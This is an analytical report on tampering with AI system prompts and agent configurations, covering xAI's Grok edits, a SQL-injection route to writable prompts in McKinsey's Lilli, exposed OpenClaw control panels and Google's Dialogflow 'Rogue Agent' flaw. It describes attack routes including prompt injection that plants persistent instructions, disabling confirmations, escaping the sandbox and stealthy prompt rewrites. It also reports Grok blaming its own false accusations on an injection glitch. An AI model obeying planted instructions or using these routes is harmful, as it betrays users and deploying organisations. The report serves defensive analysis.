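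Publishing a prompt also doesn't prove that it is the one in use or show who requested a change. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* describes the first versions xAI published as essentially technical instructions, with no evidence of influence on content. xAI had already reversed the May edit before it began publishing, so the prompts would be expected to look like this no matter who was responsible for the edit.

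DiResta (2025), in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, welcomed xAI's promise but warned that it might turn out to be "transparency theater" and end as soon as it embarrassed Musk. She proposed a stronger version, in which companies would show the history of changes to their prompts, disclose whenever they adjust a model's behaviour by hand after training, and keep audit trails for its outputs.

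xAI seems to have stopped publishing changes to Grok's prompts, though the reason is unknown. Its list of public repositories shows that the prompts were last updated on 18 November 2025, although the company was still updating other projects in September 2026. AI Toolbox's *50 Best Grok Prompts for 2026 (Copy and Paste)* (2026) gives 12 August 2026 as the release date of Grok 4.6, so the public prompts were almost nine months old when that model came out. It would be surprising if xAI had left its instructions unchanged for that long, since it revised them repeatedly in July 2025 alone.

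xAI has been more open about its coding agent, Grok Build. In July 2026, after users discovered that the agent could upload whole directories of their files to the company's servers, xAI released its entire code, including the system prompts. Willison found only a single published version, with no record of how the prompts had developed. That makes it possible to inspect the instructions at one moment, but not to discover an edit that someone made and reversed the week before.

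### Authorised by whom?

The largest gap in xAI's account is who made the May edit. The DeepLearning.AI article attributes it to an employee, but the company's statement did not. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide* notes this wording and casts suspicion on Musk. The day before the edit, he had shared a post about murdered white farmers, and Grok corrected the claim when users asked about it. The article acknowledges that there is no proof, and that staff might have acted unasked to please him. The time of the edit doesn't identify the person either, since it was the middle of the night in California but early afternoon in Qatar, where Musk was about to land.

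On the other hand, xAI promised to stop employees from bypassing review, which would make little sense if it knew that no employee had done so. The promise also doesn't cover the owner. A review rule constrains engineers because someone above them enforces it. If the owner orders a change and the reviewers approve it, the change is authorised, even if it resembles the one in May.

This matters more when customers depend on Grok. Days after the July posts, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. A group of House Democrats led by Laura Friedman asked the Defense Department whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" the version it would use, and what would prevent unauthorised changes. Publishing the prompt of the public bot on X would not resolve either question. The department would need to keep its own record of changes to its version and have the power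 to refuse them.

Later Grok controversies were of different kinds. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Grok falsely accused Musk and called for an assassination. Grok attributed this to prompt injection, which would make it an attack through the model, but a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. In November 2026, two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's ability to create sexualised images. They allege that the companies built this in as a feature, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). If so, stricter checks on unauthorised edits would not have prevented it.

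## McKinsey's Lilli: system prompts in a writable database

All the known changes to Grok's instructions came from inside xAI. In March 2026 CodeWall, a London security start-up, reported that an outsider with no password could have rewritten the instructions of Lilli, the AI platform the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. McKinsey confirmed that Lilli had a vulnerability and said it had fixed the flaw within hours. CodeWall did not report changing any instructions, and no one else is known to have changed them.

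### What Lilli does

McKinsey released Lilli to the whole firm in July 2023. According to McKinsey (2023), when a consultant types in a question, Lilli searches the firm's research, summarises the five to seven most relevant items with links, and suggests colleagues who know the subject. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 Lilli also had agents that made PowerPoint slides and adjusted the tone of reports, and that over 75% of the firm's roughly 40,000 employees used it every month.

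Erik Roth, the partner in charge of Lilli, said on McKinsey's podcast that Lilli had grown from a search tool into an "orchestration layer" that coordinates many kinds of knowledge. It sends each request to whichever model suits the job, so it needs many sets of instructions. McKinsey lets its staff use ChatGPT, but according to Entrepreneur's *McKinsey Is Using AI to Create PowerPoints*, Lilli is the only platform into which they may put confidential client data.

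### What CodeWall reported

CodeWall sells security testing by AI agents. On 28 February 2026 it had an agent look for weaknesses in Lilli from the open internet. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes more than 200 interfaces through which other programs could exchange data with Lilli, 22 of which needed no login. One of the 22 passed user input to the database unsafely, which allowed a form of SQL injection. McKinsey had applied the standard protection against this incompletely. CodeWall wrote that within two hours its agent could read and write the entire live production database.

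CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. It also found 95 prompt and model configurations, which revealed McKinsey's instructions for how Lilli should behave and what it should refuse.

Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told the technology news site The Stack that the attack used about $20 worth of tokens, the units AI companies use to bill for their models. That is a tiny price for one path in an attack tree, but it excludes the cost of building the agent and of any failed attempts on other companies. No comparable figure exists for deceiving Lilli's models because nobody has published a test of them.

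CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. The next day, McKinsey's head of security acknowledged the report, and the firm closed the open interfaces, blocked public access to their documentation and took a development environment offline. CodeWall published its account on 9 March.

Price said that neither McKinsey's own tools nor outside testers had found the flaw in more than two years, but neither company has published when the flaw first appeared. The length of the exposure is therefore unknown, though it was at most the two and a half years between Lilli's release and the repair.

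### How much did the agent actually read?

In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian considers the vulnerability credible but complains that CodeWall blurs the difference between data that its agent could have reached, data it opened and data it copied. A query can count the messages in a database without returning any of them, so a count of 46.5 million doesn't show that the agent read that many. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof. It reported 57,000 "user accounts" but only 43,000 McKinsey employees, so the first figure probably counts database records, perhaps including those of former employees.

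McKinsey (2026) replied on 11 March that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had "identified no evidence" that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or clients' confidential information. This could be true even if CodeWall's account is accurate, because CodeWall says it limited its access to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw, and the live data it specifically describes reading was about employees, such as their search histories. McKinsey did not address its employees' data or the system prompts, and it neither confirmed nor denied that an intruder could have written to the database.

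CodeWall and McKinsey differ most clearly over the files. CodeWall's headline figure is 728,000 files, but the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* describes a list of 728,000 file names. A person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the firm stored the files themselves separately and that they were "never at risk". CodeWall wrote that the names alone were sensitive, which is plausible because a name that pairs a client with a takeover target reveals the deal. CodeWall also mentioned download addresses but didn't show that anyone could have used them to open a file.

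Some later reports leave out these distinctions. Milliman, a consulting firm, describes the agent as "pulling out" all 46.5 million messages and the credentials of 57,000 users. CodeWall reported finding user accounts but did not mention passwords.

### Could an intruder have rewritten the prompts?

According to CodeWall, McKinsey kept Lilli's system prompts in the same database as the messages, so an attacker "could have rewritten those prompts". Choda (2026), in *McKinsey AI Platform Hack 2026*, points out that CodeWall does not say it altered any. A legitimate researcher would be expected to leave them unchanged, because a changed prompt would have affected consultants' work for real clients. CodeWall was already relying on a generous reading of McKinsey's rules for outside researchers. Price regards those rules as explicit permission to test, but Kiledjian notes that nobody has confirmed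 the rules covered Lilli's live systems.

The restraint leaves part of the claim untested. The faulty interface recorded users' searches, so it must have been able to write something to the database. But an operator can restrict a program to certain tables, and CodeWall published nothing to show that this program could also write to the table of prompts. It probably could, since developers often give an application one account with broad rights. It is also unknown whether Lilli would have used an altered prompt immediately or kept using a saved copy for a while.

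The number of exposed prompts is also uncertain. Jon Iwry, in Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), and several other commentators refer to 95 writable system prompts. CodeWall's post lists the 95 configurations among its agent's finds "beyond the database" and says separately that the system prompts were in the database. The commentators combine these two statements, and they may be right to do so.

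### Why writing matters more than reading

An attacker who can change Lilli's prompts can affect work that staff have not yet begun, whereas read access exposes only what the database already contains. If a prompt applies to every question, changing one row in a table alters the answers that tens of thousands of people receive. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that this takes no new software release. For a consulting firm, stolen messages might still be the more expensive loss at first, because they could contain clients' merger plans.

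McKinsey has said that Lilli receives more than 500,000 prompts a month, or roughly 700 an hour. A bad instruction that stayed in place for sixteen hours, the length of Grok's July failure, could affect about 11,000 user prompts, or fewer if the altered system prompt governed only one of Lilli's functions.

CodeWall suggests several uses for such access. An intruder could make Lilli slip confidential information into its answers, in the hope that consultants will paste it into documents for outsiders, but an intruder who can already read the database has little need of this. Removing Lilli's safety instructions is more serious, because it could make the model more likely to follow instructions that someone has planted in a document.

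CodeWall also imagines an attacker subtly distorting financial models and strategic advice. This is hard to do because a system prompt applies to many kinds of questions, and the attacker has to change the answers that matter while leaving the rest looking normal. Whoever edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 failed at this, and users noticed within hours. But Grok's users could compare its replies in public, whereas a consultant who receives a slightly slanted market summary sees only that summary and may attribute any oddity to the model's ordinary mistakes.

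Early in Lilli's rollout, McKinsey's developers made a small change to how the system divided documents into passages, and the model began to hallucinate. McKinsey's *Five lessons from Lilli’s development* recounts that the team quickly paused deployment to correct the problem. Those developers knew what they had just changed, but after a secret edit, the staff would see worse answers without knowing where to look for the cause. The edit would also bypass the trials with small groups of users that, according to McKinsey's *Building Lilli at the speed of change*, come before any new capability reaches the whole firm.

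### Would a changed prompt leave a trace?

CodeWall claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* repeats the claim and adds that nobody would have noticed. Kiledjian calls the claim too absolute, because detection depends on whether the organisation logs changes to its database, keeps earlier versions of its configuration and looks for unusual behaviour. CodeWall is right in a narrower sense, because security tools that look for changed program files or strange processes would miss an edit to a database row, which causes neither.

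A database audit log, which records who changed what, would record the edit if McKinsey had enabled one for the prompts, but the entry might still look innocent. As Choda explains, the intruder's requests ran with the application's own privileges, so the log would show Lilli's software changing Lilli's prompts. If staff normally edit prompts through that software, an investigator would have to notice that no employee had made this edit.

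A version history makes this much easier. It keeps each earlier text with its date and the name of the person who replaced it, so staff can see which words changed and restore the old ones. But if the history is in the same database and the same account can write to it, an intruder can falsify it along with the prompt. A backup from the previous night would also reveal the change, but only if someone compared it with the current prompt.

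McKinsey has not said which of these records it keeps. Its investigators presumably had some logs, and their finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as those logs. Databases routinely record writes for crash recovery but are much less likely to record reads, so logs detailed enough to rule out unauthorised reading would probably also have shown a changed prompt. Iwry recommends that companies ask after such an incident whether anyone altered the model's behaviour and whether they need to recheck its answers. McKinsey has not publicly answered either question.

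### Treating prompts as code

Software companies usually keep their code in a repository that records every version. A programmer proposes a change, a colleague reviews it, and automated tests run before release. If McKinsey had handled Lilli's prompts this way and shipped them with the software, the same flaw would still have exposed the messages. But Lilli would not have loaded its prompts from the live database, so an intruder would also have had to break into the release process to change them.

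A company can also leave its prompts in a database and add an integrity check. When a reviewer approves a prompt, a program computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text that changes if anyone alters even one character. Lilli would recompute the hash before using the prompt and reject any text that didn't match. An intruder who could edit both the prompt and the stored hash would defeat this check. A digital signature is stronger because producing a valid one requires a secret key that the company can keep off the server.

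| Where the prompts are | What an intruder with the application's database access could do | Record of a change | Speed of an honest edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary database rows | Read and rewrite them | Only what the database happens to log | Immediate |
| Signed rows, with a separate account for editing | Read them | Earlier versions and the editor's name | Minutes, plus the time for approval |
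| Reviewed code, released with the software | Nothing, unless the database holds a copy | Every version, with author and reviewer | The time a software release takes |

The slower methods make prompts harder to change. McKinsey's developers found that software engineers could not write good prompts alone. They needed experts in each subject, and the team had to keep revising the wording as feedback came in. A tax specialist who wants to correct one sentence may not know how to use a code repository, and won't want to wait a week for the next release. Slow methods are also a problem in emergencies, as when xAI hurriedly added a line to stop Grok from recommending the death penalty. However, after a different mistake with Lilli, McKinsey decided that more frequent sign-offs slow development a bit but save time overall by reducing errors and rework.

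CodeWall counted 384,000 AI assistants on the platform, too many for any team to put each one's instructions through full code review. It would make more sense to require review and a signature for prompts that affect the whole firm, and to keep only a version history for an assistant that one consultant uses. The separate editing account in the table, which Choda also recommends, would have blocked this route even without review. It offers less protection when an attacker starts with legitimate permission to edit, as with Google's Dialogflow CX.

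None of this protects the documents that Lilli searches. CodeWall reported finding 3.68 million passages from McKinsey's research, which Lilli draws on for its answers. An intruder who could alter those passages, or the labels that determine which ones Lilli retrieves, could mislead consultants without changing a prompt. Lilli would repeat false figures from a document in its answers, and it might also obey instructions planted there. A model that resists prompt injection is less likely to obey the instructions, but it cannot detect that the figures are false.

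### Similar finds elsewhere

CodeWall then asked its agent which other firms were likely to have the same problems, and the agent named Boston Consulting Group (BCG). CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* describes another interface that needed no login, this time with permission to alter the data BCG uses for workforce and merger analysis. BCG fixed it on 14 March, two days after CodeWall found it. Because CodeWall looked where it expected to succeed, the two cases can't show how common such flaws are. They were also good advertising for CodeWall, and SC Media UK's October report on the company's funding, *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents*, cites both.

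Another security firm had a similar result without using an AI agent. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx describe examining an unnamed large organisation's AI assistant after reading the news about McKinsey. A debugging server had exposed an administrator's password, which let them into a control panel where they could change the assistant's configuration. The organisation has since fixed the problem.

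## OpenClaw: agent control panels open to the internet

By the end of January 2026, more than 21,000 copies of the AI agent OpenClaw had control panels that anyone on the internet could reach. Their owners had set them up that way, usually to use the agent from anywhere. Most of the panels required a password or token, but an unknown number let anyone in without one.

OpenClaw is free AI agent software that people run on their own computers or on rented servers. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January at the request of Anthropic, whose Claude models have a similar name. It became OpenClaw a few days later. Owners connect it to a model they choose and talk to it through WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. It can answer their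 email, book a restaurant, browse the web and run programs, often on its own initiative.

Steinberger described OpenClaw as an unfinished hobby project and wrote, "Most non-techies should not install this." Cruz quotes this warning in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, along with Steinberger's remark that the project had drawn two million visitors in a week. The installer also warned users that the agent could run commands and read files, and it stopped if they declined, but many users accepted.

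### What the panel controls

An OpenClaw panel covers most of the configuration and control layer for one installation. The owner uses it to connect accounts, change settings and give the agent orders. The panel can also display the settings file that holds the agent's credentials, which were stored in plain text in January.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester and founder of the firm DVULN, was among the first to describe what an outsider could do with a badly configured panel. According to Krebs on Security (2026), O'Reilly found that a visitor could read every credential the agent used and download months of private messages and attachments from all the connected chat services. The visitor could also write to the owner's contacts as the owner and filter or alter what the agent showed the owner. Cardiet (2026), in *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw*, describes filtering or altering the agent's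 output as only a possible result of a break-in. Constantinescu (2026), in *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks*, adds that a few panels let visitors run commands on the underlying computer without logging in.

An OpenClaw panel includes a chat window where the agent takes orders from whoever is using it, so an intruder could direct the agent immediately without changing its configuration. An intruder in McKinsey's database might have rewritten Lilli's instructions, but would then have had to wait for a consultant to ask a question. Changing the configuration in OpenClaw was still useful for keeping control after the owner had noticed something odd.

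### Why outside visitors counted as local

Many programs treat a connection from their own machine as safe, on the assumption that anyone sitting at the machine already controls it. OpenClaw likewise approved local connections automatically, which was convenient for an owner who ran it and opened its panel in a browser on the same laptop.

The problem arose when owners put a reverse proxy in front of OpenClaw. A reverse proxy is a common type of server program that receives requests from the internet and passes them to software running behind it. When the proxy ran on the same machine as OpenClaw, every request reached OpenClaw from that machine's own address, even if it had come from the internet, so OpenClaw approved strangers as if they were the owner.

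In *Caught in the Wild*, Fogel and Cohen (2026) traced this fault in the program's code and found a second one. If the owner had set neither a password nor a token, the software didn't require one. An owner could therefore leave a panel open to everyone without deliberately turning off any protection.

Researchers disagree about whether OpenClaw had a third fault, accepting connections from every network as soon as it was installed. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* says it did, but Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that it accepted only local connections unless the owner changed the setting. Cruz's walk-through of the set-up fits the Censys account better because it shows the owner choosing between local and wider access. The unsafe default was probably the missing password, and owners usually chose the wider access themselves.

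Exposing the control panel to the internet was an easy decision for users. Cruz found that most people ran OpenClaw on rented servers, as many online influencers recommended. A panel that opens only on the server itself is of little use to somebody at home. When users tried to connect from outside, the software blocked them, but its error message included the name of a setting that would relax the check. Even with a login in place, the software accepted a one-letter password.

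### Counting the panels

Several security firms regularly scan the whole internet and can recognise an OpenClaw panel by its title or icon. MITRE (2026) dates O'Reilly's find to 25 January. Bitsight (Cruz's employer), Censys and SecurityScorecard published larger counts over the next two weeks. In March, Etay Maor of the security firm Cato Networks ran a live search during a VentureBeat interview, reposted by Claw Times, and got a far higher number. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) then reported a much lower one.

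| Date in 2026 | Count | Source | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds | MITRE, on O'Reilly's find | Panels that one researcher found |
| 27 January | Almost 1,000 | Cruz | Different installations seen since 1 January |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Pages with one of the panel's two earlier titles |
| 8 February | Over 30,000 | Cruz | Different installations seen on any day since 27 January |
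| 9 February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard | Installations recognised by the panel's icon |
| February | 135,000 | CyberDesserts, citing SecurityScorecard | Installations on a counter updated every 15 minutes |
| March | Almost 500,000 | Claw Times, on Maor's search | Results of a live search using Censys |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts | Installations that Censys had just confirmed as live |

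Much of the early growth was real. Censys saw the number rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, and Bitsight's daily scans recorded a 177% jump between 27 and 28 January, just after Google searches for "clawdbot" peaked.

Some of the later growth in the counts came from changes in method. SecurityScorecard's researchers reported that the total rose from 24,034 to 40,214 within a day, but the first number came from searching for page titles and the second from matching icons, so the difference doesn't measure growth alone. Only 23,505 of the 40,214 showed an active control panel, which is not far above Censys's count by title nine days earlier. The total also counts installations rather than machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives 28,663 internet addresses for the 40,214 instances, or about 1.4 instances per address.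 Bitsight's 30,000 includes installations that were online for only one day.

The two March figures come from the same search engine within days of each other, yet one is eight times the other. CyberDesserts counted only hosts that Censys had identified as OpenClaw and whose responses it had just checked. Maor's broader count may include pages that resembled OpenClaw or had already gone offline, so CyberDesserts' figure of 63,070 is safer.

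CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by 53% after February, from 135,000, as owners responded to the publicity. But this compares Censys's March count with another firm's earlier count. Censys's March count is nearly three times its own January count, although Censys changed its search between the two. Exposure may have risen steeply and then fallen, but these counts don't show by how much.

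### Reachable, open or vulnerable

News reports often conflated three different findings. A panel is reachable if a stranger's browser can load its first page. It is open if the stranger can use it without a valid password or token. It is vulnerable if the software behind it has a known flaw. A reachable panel with a strong password and current software is not open or vulnerable, though exposing it to the internet may still be unwise.

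Nearly all the large counts are of panels that could be reached from the internet, whether or not they required a login. Censys noted that most of those it found still required a token. Cardiet likewise warned that screenshots of long lists of search results were misleading, because the danger lay in the smaller number of panels without working authentication. That number is hard to estimate. HackingPassion, a hacking blog, reports that O'Reilly's search returned over 1,800 panels, of which eight were completely open, 47 had working logins and the rest fell somewhere in between. If those figures are right, hardly anyone had examined the panels closely enough to classify most of them, and the figures can't be scaled up to 40,000.

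The best-known figure for vulnerable installations is SecurityScorecard's 63%, but it doesn't match the firm's other numbers. Infosecurity Magazine reports it alongside 12,812 instances that an attacker could use to take over the host machine, which is 32% of the 40,214 instances, or 45% of the 28,663 addresses. The 63% may include less serious flaws. Within days, SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gave 35.4% instead, which matches the firm's updated totals of about 15,200 vulnerable instances and 42,900 addresses. TechRadar's *'The math is simple'*, which also mentions restrictions China imposed in March, still repeats the older percentage.

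One of the most serious flaws let an attacker obtain the owner's token through the browser and take control if the owner clicked a malicious link. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* warned that this applied even to installations that accepted only local connections, which no internet scan would have counted. The scans therefore miss some installations that an attacker could have reached another way, even though they overstate the number of panels that a stranger could open directly.

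### What is known about actual harm

None of the counts measures theft or damage. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the first 40,214 instances to "prior breach activity". In *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026), SiliconANGLE inferred from this that some of the systems had already been compromised. But SecurityScorecard explains that the phrase means that the organisation hosting the installation had appeared in records of earlier breaches. Those breaches might have nothing to do with OpenClaw.

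Other reports made stronger claims. In April, Çelebi (2026) wrote that hackers were compromising more than 28,000 systems. That figure is SecurityScorecard's count of addresses with a reachable panel. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes all of the roughly 1,800 panels as having leaked sensitive data.

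There is better evidence that attackers were trying. Fogel and Cohen, of the security firm Pillar Security, put a decoy online that imitated an OpenClaw installation, and the first probes arrived within minutes. Some visitors tried prompt injection. The more sophisticated ones ignored the model and requested settings and chat histories directly from the control interface, in a way that showed they had read the program's code. This is a rare direct observation of attackers choosing between the model and the configuration, and it supports the weakest-link argument. The sample is small, though. All the traffic that Fogel and Cohen list came from seven addresses, 67% of it from just one, and some of the requests appeared to be meant for a different program and could not have worked.

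OpenClaw was an attractive target for mass attacks because thousands of people had installed it in the same way. However, the University of Toronto said in an early February notice that there was no confirmed widespread exploitation of the browser flaw. Claw Times attributes a 22 February listing on BreachForums, a criminal marketplace, to OpenClaw's weak central control. The listing is some evidence of a break-in, but little evidence of how many there were. The best-documented intrusions are still those O'Reilly carried out to report the problem.

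### MITRE's investigation

On 9 February MITRE published a rapid investigation of four OpenClaw incidents that researchers had found or demonstrated. The first was O'Reilly's discovery of the panels. The second involved skills, which are add-on packages that OpenClaw users share to teach the agent new tasks. O'Reilly published a skill that promised to help people think like Elon Musk, and used a script to add 4,000 false downloads so that it would look popular. The skill showed a harmless message to anyone who used it, but a malicious version could have stolen their credentials.

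The third incident was the one-click flaw. According to MITRE, an attacker who exploited it could change the agent's configuration so that it no longer asked the user to confirm its actions, and could then escape the agent's restricted environment. In the fourth, the security firm HiddenLayer planted instructions in a web page. The model followed them, which made a lasting addition to the agent's future system prompts, through which the attacker could keep sending it orders.

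MITRE lists configuration change among the most common techniques in the four cases, along with prompt injection and misuse of the agent's tools. Four incidents that happened to attract attention can't establish what is common in general, but they do show how the routes combine. HiddenLayer had to deceive the model only once, because the altered configuration made further deception unnecessary, much as in the example of the retailer's refund limit. A model that refused the first instruction would have protected the configuration in that case, but not in the case of an owner whose panel was open.

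The investigation also suggests remedies for most techniques, such as requiring human approval or restricting what tools may do with untrusted text. For configuration change, MITRE listed the remedy as "Still Under Investigation".

### Were the mistakes new?

MITRE reported seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw" and wrote that agents of this kind create entirely new paths for attack. But O'Reilly told 404 Media that every flaw in the research had been a problem in ordinary software for decades, and that exposed administration pages were "as old as the web itself". Operators of industrial equipment, for example, have long left default passwords in place.

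O'Reilly is right that intruders get in through familiar weaknesses. Misplaced trust in local connections, missing passwords and unvetted add-ons all existed long before language models, and developers already knew how to prevent them. MITRE's case is stronger for what an intruder can do once inside. An old administration page might have controlled one website or machine, whereas an OpenClaw panel could control its owner's email, chats, files and work accounts together, and the intruder could use them by typing requests in plain English. The attack HiddenLayer demonstrated, which hid instructions in a web page, also has no close equivalent in a conventional administration page.

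The people making the mistakes had also changed. 404 Media observed that people with little or no command-line experience were now using AI to build complicated systems without understanding how they worked. O'Reilly welcomed the newcomers but thought they would have to learn security as fast as they were learning to build.

### Repairs and slow updates

On 26 January, the day after MITRE's date for O'Reilly's discovery, the developers corrected the handling of reverse proxies, required a login by default and removed the option of running without one. O'Reilly, who wrote some of the fixes, told 404 Media that Steinberger had "no ego about it". A release on 29 January fixed three more serious flaws, including the one that needed only a click. The software had been public only since November, so the flaws had existed for less than three months.

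Individual installations stayed exposed for longer. Google runs one Dialogflow CX console for all its customers, so it can repair a flaw for everyone at once. OpenClaw's developers could only publish a new version and hope that owners would install it. The panel's title gives a rough measure of how many did, because the software's name changed between versions. Of the 23,505 active panels that SecurityScorecard found in early February, 22% had the OpenClaw name introduced in the 29 January release. The other 78% were still titled Clawdbot or Moltbot, so they probably lacked that release's repairs.

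Some of these copies were already outdated when they were installed. Cruz found that the number of Moltbot installations kept rising after the project became OpenClaw, but could not establish why. In March, Claw Times' repost of the VentureBeat interview reported that most administrators had still not updated.

Closing a panel to outside connections also removes it from the scans, even if the owner hasn't updated anything. This blocks the most direct route in, but CyberDesserts points out that it leaves the agent's permissions, any harmful skills and the risk of prompt injection in place. Closing the panel also doesn't cancel credentials that someone may already have copied, which is why SecurityScorecard advised owners to replace all their keys after updating.

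### OpenClaw in late 2026

Steinberger has since joined OpenAI, and a foundation now runs the project, according to ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026). In September the security firm Trail of Bits completed an audit of the software. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two high-severity and none critical, and says the developers had fixed everything that needed action. One recurring fault let a running task keep using a permission after the owner had withdrawn it, a problem that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners had warned about in agents generally.

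An audit of the code can't determine how thousands of owners have set up their own copies, so the defaults still matter. OpenClaw 2.0 rebuilt the browser panel and let several people share one agent session (Pogorelec, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, 31 August 2026). ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, describes a simpler installation and a dedicated store for credentials. The store doesn't encrypt them, however. The new version also has a sandbox where the agent can run untrusted code without reaching the rest of the machine, but owners have to switch it on themselves. In November, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) still warned companies about the software.

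## Google's Dialogflow CX: one editing permission that reached every agent

The security firm Varonis found a flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX that could have let someone with permission to edit one agent control other agents they had no permission to edit. Unlike some OpenClaw panels, which strangers could open, the flaw was usable only by someone who already had that editing permission. Varonis named it Rogue Agent and published it in July 2026, after Google had fixed it. Neither company has reported any sign that an attacker used it.

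### How staff edit an agent

Dialogflow CX is a Google Cloud service for building chatbots and voice assistants, mostly for customer service. Google Cloud's *Flow-based agent basics* compares a Dialogflow agent to a call-centre worker trained to handle the conversations a company expects. Thoughtworks' *Google Dialogflow CX* (2026) explains that the service combines two ways of building an agent. Designers can map out a conversation in advance as a "flow", or write a "playbook" of instructions from which a Gemini model generates replies.

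A playbook does much the same job as a system prompt, but it can also contain a program. Google's reference for programmers lists a goal, optional step-by-step instructions and an optional code block among a playbook's parts. Code blocks are written in Python, and Google Cloud's *Dialogflow release notes* date the feature to 24 April 2025. They are useful for tasks that a model does unreliably, such as arithmetic. The retailer from the earlier example could use one to check whether an order is less than thirty days old. According to Google Cloud's *Code blocks*, the code can also run before the model chooses each action, or make the agent give a fixed reply.

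Staff edit all this in an orchestration console. Each agent belongs to a project, the container in which a Google Cloud customer groups related services. An administrator can give a colleague rights over every agent in the project or, as Google Cloud's *Access control* describes, over one named agent "but not other agents in the project". Rogue Agent allowed someone with permission to edit one agent to reach the others in the same project.

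### What Varonis found

Code blocks run in an environment that Google manages on its own servers. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) reports that all agents using code blocks in the same project shared one environment. A single file there controlled how all their code blocks ran, and any code block could overwrite it. Someone who could edit one agent could therefore change what happened in all of them.

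Code blocks could read the conversation so far and dictate the agent's reply, so an intruder who replaced the file could have done both for every agent that shared it. The intruder could have sent copies of customers' conversations elsewhere, or made an agent ask a customer to log in again and then collected the password. The customer would have had little reason to suspect the request, since it would have appeared in the company's own chat window.

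The Hacker News points out that none of this touched the model. The code could answer customers in its place.

Varonis also found that the environment had unrestricted internet access and exposed a credential for one of Google's own service accounts. The account had few privileges, so the credential was of little immediate use to an attacker.

### How serious was it?

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released an initial fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June, about seven months after the report. Varonis published its account on 7 July. The flaw existed for at most about fourteen months, because Dialogflow CX had no code blocks before April 2025.

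Google has not explained why it took so much longer than McKinsey or OpenClaw's developers, who fixed their most urgent flaws within about a day. Separating agents that share an environment is probably more work than requiring a login, and it is harder to do while customers are using the service.

Because the attack required editing rights, The Hacker News concludes that the realistic attackers were a malicious insider or someone with a stolen developer account. The flaw also affected only agents with code blocks, although Varonis sometimes refers more loosely to "every agent in the same GCP project". Varonis's researchers tested the attack only in their own Google Cloud environment. Varonis cites an estimate that 80% of the Fortune 500 actively use AI agents, but that figure includes agents of every kind and doesn't measure how many companies used Dialogflow's code blocks.

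Google said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) that it has "no known indication of customer compromise" and that "No customer action is required." Varonis writes that both companies recommend customers check their agents for suspicious changes. These statements are compatible if Google meant only that customers have nothing to install. A company that wants to know whether somebody misused the flaw before June still has to investigate. Google is better placed to do this because it runs the environment, but it didn't say in its statement which records it examined.

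### When editing text means running code

Rogue Agent required permission to update playbooks. Because a playbook holds both text and code, anyone with that permission can run programs on Google's servers. A company might reasonably give it to a copywriter hired to make the agent more polite, since it sounds like permission to change wording. Anyone who stole the copywriter's password would then have it too. The Hacker News advises companies to treat the right to edit an agent as control over the software that runs it.

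Editing an agent's instructions alone would already be powerful, as the changes to Grok's system prompt showed. But the model may ignore the instructions or follow them so clumsily that users notice. Code does the same thing every time, and it can copy a conversation without changing what the customer sees.

Varonis acknowledges that code blocks ran Python by design; the flaw was how much that Python could reach. Google's fix therefore probably leaves the permission with considerable power over the one agent it covers, since the documentation presents reading customers' messages and dictating replies as ordinary features. A company that follows least privilege would need to know this before deciding who may edit. Separate permissions from Google for text and code would help, as would requiring a second person to approve any code change.

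Google had made a similar mistake before it introduced code blocks. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-12952* describes a flaw in Dialogflow's webhooks, the connections through which an agent calls other software. A developer with permission to edit an agent's webhooks could gain powers over services across the project. Google fixed the flaw in February 2025.

### Isolation that customers cannot inspect

Suppose the retailer runs two agents in the same project, one for complaints and one for questions about store-card payments, and both use code blocks. It hires a contractor and restricts the contractor's account to the complaints agent. Google's permission check correctly blocks the contractor from editing the store-card agent. But before the fix, the contractor could still have changed that agent's behaviour through the environment both agents shared.

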